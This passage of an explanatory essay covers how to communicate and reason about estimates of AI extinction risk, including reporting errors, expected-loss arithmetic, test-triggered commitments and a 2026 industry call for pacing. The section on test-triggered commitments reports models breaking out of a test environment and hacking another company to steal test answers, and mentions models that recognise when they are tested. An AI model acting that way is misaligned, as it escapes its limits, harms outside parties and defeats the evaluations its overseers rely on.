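> I put the probability that AI causes human extinction or permanent disempowerment, by any route, by the end of 2100 at 5%. About a fifth of that is extinction. I think there is a 50% chance that somebody builds superintelligence by then and a 10% chance of one of these outcomes if they do, and I assume no risk if they don't. These figures are judgements, and I could defend 3% or 25% instead of 10%, mostly because I don't know whether people could correct a superintelligent system.

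To a legislator:

> If somebody builds AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, I think there is about a 10% chance that by the end of 2100 AI will have killed everyone or left people permanently without control over their future. I think there is an even chance that somebody builds such AI by then. The 10% takes into account the laws I expect governments to pass, and would be higher if they passed none. Serious forecasters give figures far below and far above mine.

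To a newspaper reader:

> If somebody builds AI far more capable than any human, I think there is about a 1 in 10 chance that by the end of 2100 it will have killed everyone or permanently taken away people's control over their future. Other people who study the question disagree with this estimate.

Each answer puts the outcome, the period and the condition in the same sentence as the number, so an editor who keeps only that sentence keeps all of them. The rest of the answer depends on how the reader will use it. The researcher needs the parts of the estimate to argue with them. The legislator needs to know that the figure already assumes some new laws, because otherwise she might use it as a reason not to pass them.

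The range from 3% to 25% also needs a label. It covers the answers the forecaster herself could defend, but a reader could easily mistake it for the range of expert opinion, which is much wider.

When a headline has no room for the condition "if superintelligence is built", the newspaper should use the forecaster's 5%, which already includes the chance that nobody builds it.

### Common reporting errors

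The table shows ways accurate figures turn into false ones. The false versions are invented, but the surveys and forecasts behind the second, fourth and fifth rows are real.

| Error | Accurate statement | False version | How to spot it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping "or disempowerment" | A 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment, given superintelligence | "A 10% chance of extinction, given superintelligence" | The original question contains an "or" and the report doesn't |
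| Turning concern into belief | 73% of Americans are concerned that AI could threaten human survival | "73% expect AI to wipe us out" | The pollster asked about worry, and the report uses "expect" or "believe" |
| Dropping the condition | A 10% chance, if somebody builds superintelligence | "A 10% chance" | The "if" has gone, or the same person gives a lower figure elsewhere |
| Treating one person as the experts | Evan Hubinger puts extinction within a decade above 10% | "Experts put extinction within a decade above 10%" | "Experts" appears without a survey or a number of respondents |
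| Mixing periods and outcomes | Sceptics gave 0.12% for existential catastrophe by 2100, and 30% for a wider set of harms within 1,000 years | "Even sceptics see a 30% risk of extinction" | The figure has no date |

The errors multiply when they occur together. A journalist who drops both "or disempowerment" and "if somebody builds superintelligence" reports the forecaster's 1% chance of extinction as 10%.

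Errors can also make the danger look smaller. Someone who wants to reassure people could quote her 1% as her estimate of existential risk and leave out the four percentage points she gives to permanent disempowerment.

### When the exact probability doesn't matter

Two people can sometimes choose the same policy without agreeing on any of these numbers. In a simple expected-loss calculation, a measure is worth its cost if

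*C* < *p* × *r* × *L*,

where *C* is the cost, *p* the probability of catastrophe, *r* the share of that probability the measure removes, and *L* the loss if the catastrophe happens. Suppose the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, and count costs in lives too, because money and medical progress could have saved people in other ways. The table compares two measures, with invented costs and effects.

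| | Testing programme | Long pause |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in lives | 100,000 | 100 million |
| Share of the risk removed | One tenth | One half |
| Expected lives saved if the risk is 1% | 8 million | 40 million |
| Expected lives saved if the risk is 25% | 200 million | 1 billion |
| Lowest risk that justifies the measure | 0.0125% | 2.5% |

The testing programme is justified whether the probability is 1% or 25%, so people with those estimates can start it without settling their disagreement. They do have to settle it before deciding on the pause, which is justified at 25% but not at 1%. At 1%, the medicines and economic growth it delays would have saved more people than the pause would.

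The last row is the most useful because a person who can't choose between 0.5% and 20% may still be confident that the risk is above 0.0125%, or 1 in 8,000. But one sceptic in the adversarial collaboration put the risk at one in a billion, and at that level the testing programme would save less than one life.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They doubt the probabilities, though using a minimum instead of an exact figure partly answers that objection. Their other objection, that a policy's effects are uncertain "not just in magnitude but also in direction", is harder to answer. If a measure *increased* the risk by a tenth, perhaps by helping a less careful country take the lead, the most worried person would have the strongest reason to oppose it. People who agree on the probability may therefore still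 have to argue about whether the measure works.

Some sceptics in the adversarial collaboration reached a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. Rosenberg and colleagues quote one who wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying, because both were far too high. These were individual comments, and the group never voted on them. The second comment also described an event that humanity could survive, not an existential catastrophe. In the table, the second sceptic's view holds for the testing programme but not for the pause.

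### Precaution and Pascal's mugging

A precautionary policy, such as the proposed ban on superintelligence, restricts AI before anyone has shown that it is dangerous, because a government that waits for proof may act too late.

Kapoor and Narayanan describe the drawbacks of restricting AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). Governments could partly enforce limits on nuclear weapons because these need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Kapoor and Narayanan see no such bottleneck for AI, because the main techniques are widely known and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. A government that wanted to keep dangerous capabilities out of reach would therefore have to control more and more, including what researchers may publish. They also cite encryption software, which the US government once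 restricted because criminals might use it. Courts and officials later removed the restrictions, and online banking came to depend on the technology.

Supporters of a treaty reply that advanced chips could be the bottleneck, since inspectors could track them. That would work less well as training got cheaper. The essay also deals mainly with misuse, where a few months' delay helps little if attackers eventually get the same model. A few months could help more if researchers are trying to work out how to control a system before anyone builds it.

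Delaying AI would also harm people, such as those who die of a disease it would have helped to cure. Nobody knows how many people that would be, and the 100 million in the table could be far too high or too low. The number depends on how powerful AI becomes. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases within a few years expects it to be very capable, so they should be slower to dismiss the danger by arguing that AI will never be powerful.

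A more philosophical objection is Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment from Eliezer Yudkowsky. A stranger threatens to use magic to kill an enormous number of people unless you give him your money. You think he is almost certainly lying, but however small the chance that he isn't, he can name enough victims to make paying look like the right choice. A person who decides only by multiplying probabilities by losses can therefore be exploited by anyone who threatens a large enough loss.

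The same thing can happen with AI if the loss includes everyone who might ever live. Suppose that is 10^30 people. A pause that lowered the risk of extinction by one in a trillion would then save 10^18 lives in expectation, enough to outweigh almost any harm it did. But an opponent could claim that the pause has a one-in-a-trillion chance of *causing* extinction and reject it by the same arithmetic, so the decision would depend on which side made its claim last.

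This objection, like the comparison with Pascal's wager, works only against arguments that depend on astronomical losses. The calculation for the testing programme counted only people alive today, and the programme would pass even at the median sceptic's probability of 0.12%. People don't agree on when a probability becomes too small to act on, but very few would ignore a 1% chance of dying this year.

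### Commitments triggered by test results

A government or company can also promise to take a burdensome step later, but only if a specified test gives a specified result. A sceptic can accept this more easily than an immediate pause because she doubts the test will ever give that result. In the adversarial collaboration, the median sceptic gave a 1% chance that evaluators would conclude by 2030 that AI could survive and spread on its own. If that finding triggered the long pause, the expected loss by her estimate would be 1 million lives instead of 100 million. The median concerned participant put the chance of that finding at 25%, and would get a pause in the situation where it seemed most necessary.

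The weakness is that a promise is easiest to make before anyone has to keep it. Most of the sceptics didn't expect the finding to change their estimates much, so they might want to back out when it arrived. Companies face the same temptation. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that several outside experts thought the incident might have reached the "critical" level in OpenAI's safety policy, at which the company has pledged to pause development until it has better controls. OpenAI had not confirmed whether the incident reached that level. It deactivated the unreleased model involved and restricted access to it, much less than a pause in development.

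An outside judge would help, since a company that runs the test and bears the consequences of the result has a conflict of interest. A precise trigger would also help. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when developers build AI above a specified level of capability, so evaluators would at least know what to look for. They would still have to deal with models that recognise when they are being tested. A trigger based on deaths, like the thresholds in state laws, would be easier to check but might come too late.

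### Measures useful on any view

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, meaning improving society's ability to limit harm and recover from it. They recommend many measures they call "no regret" because these would help whatever AI turns out to be. Examples include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more research on risks. Their later essay adds practical examples, including better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals and power grids find flaws in their software.

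People with very different views can support this list. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, calls their picture of AI "deeply wrong" but accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct. Officials who mainly fear losing to China also have a reason to support the list. In July 2026, RAND argued that a country that loses the initial race to advanced AI could still come out ahead if it managed the risks better than the winner.

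But some kinds of resilience are useful only on some views of the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour competition and the open release of models, though they say this might make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend it cautiously and want governments to be ready to change course. Someone who puts the risk at 25% will doubt that governments could, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

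A worried person can also object that the uncontroversial measures are too weak. Patched hospital software would help against ordinary hackers, but probably not much against a system far better at hacking than the best humans. Governments have also been slow to adopt even these measures, which can't lower the risk until they are carried out. Kapoor and Narayanan admit this, and blame the delay partly on the number of agencies and organisations that have to cooperate.

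### An option to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* that society "may need the option to buy time". They asked the US government to support work on the tools for it, without naming a probability. Like the testing programme in the table, this option costs relatively little to build, and people can agree that it should exist even if they disagree about whether they will ever need it.

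The request was for governments as well as companies because no company wants to slow down alone while its rivals pull ahead, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains. The tools would have to let each company check that the others had slowed down too.

Some reports dropped the condition. Notebookcheck ran the headline *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*, but its article describes a request for tools that would make a slowdown possible "if necessary". Calling the signatories "AI company staff" without giving a number would also be an error. According to a count that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), about 10% of employees at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and Google DeepMind signed, although they included many of the best-known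 names.

Not all the signatories expected the option to work. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google said deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good. He signed because he would rather have a plan than a panicked response to a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know what form the tools should take.

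By September, Dario Amodei, who had signed the statement as Anthropic's chief executive, was urging companies to slow down, as White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. Anthropic called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing as soon as possible", according to Fortune (2026). But in November, Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained that nobody yet knew what pacing would involve. He thinks it is easy to favour pacing in general but much harder to defend any particular method, because every method has flaws.

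People with very different estimates could sign the same request because the statement left out both the probability and the mechanism. Before anyone can use the option, governments will have to settle the mechanism by deciding which systems it covers, who checks them and what would justify slowing down. A slowdown of a few weeks might pass the expected-loss test at almost any of the signatories' estimates, but one of several years might bring back the disagreement about probability that the statement avoided.
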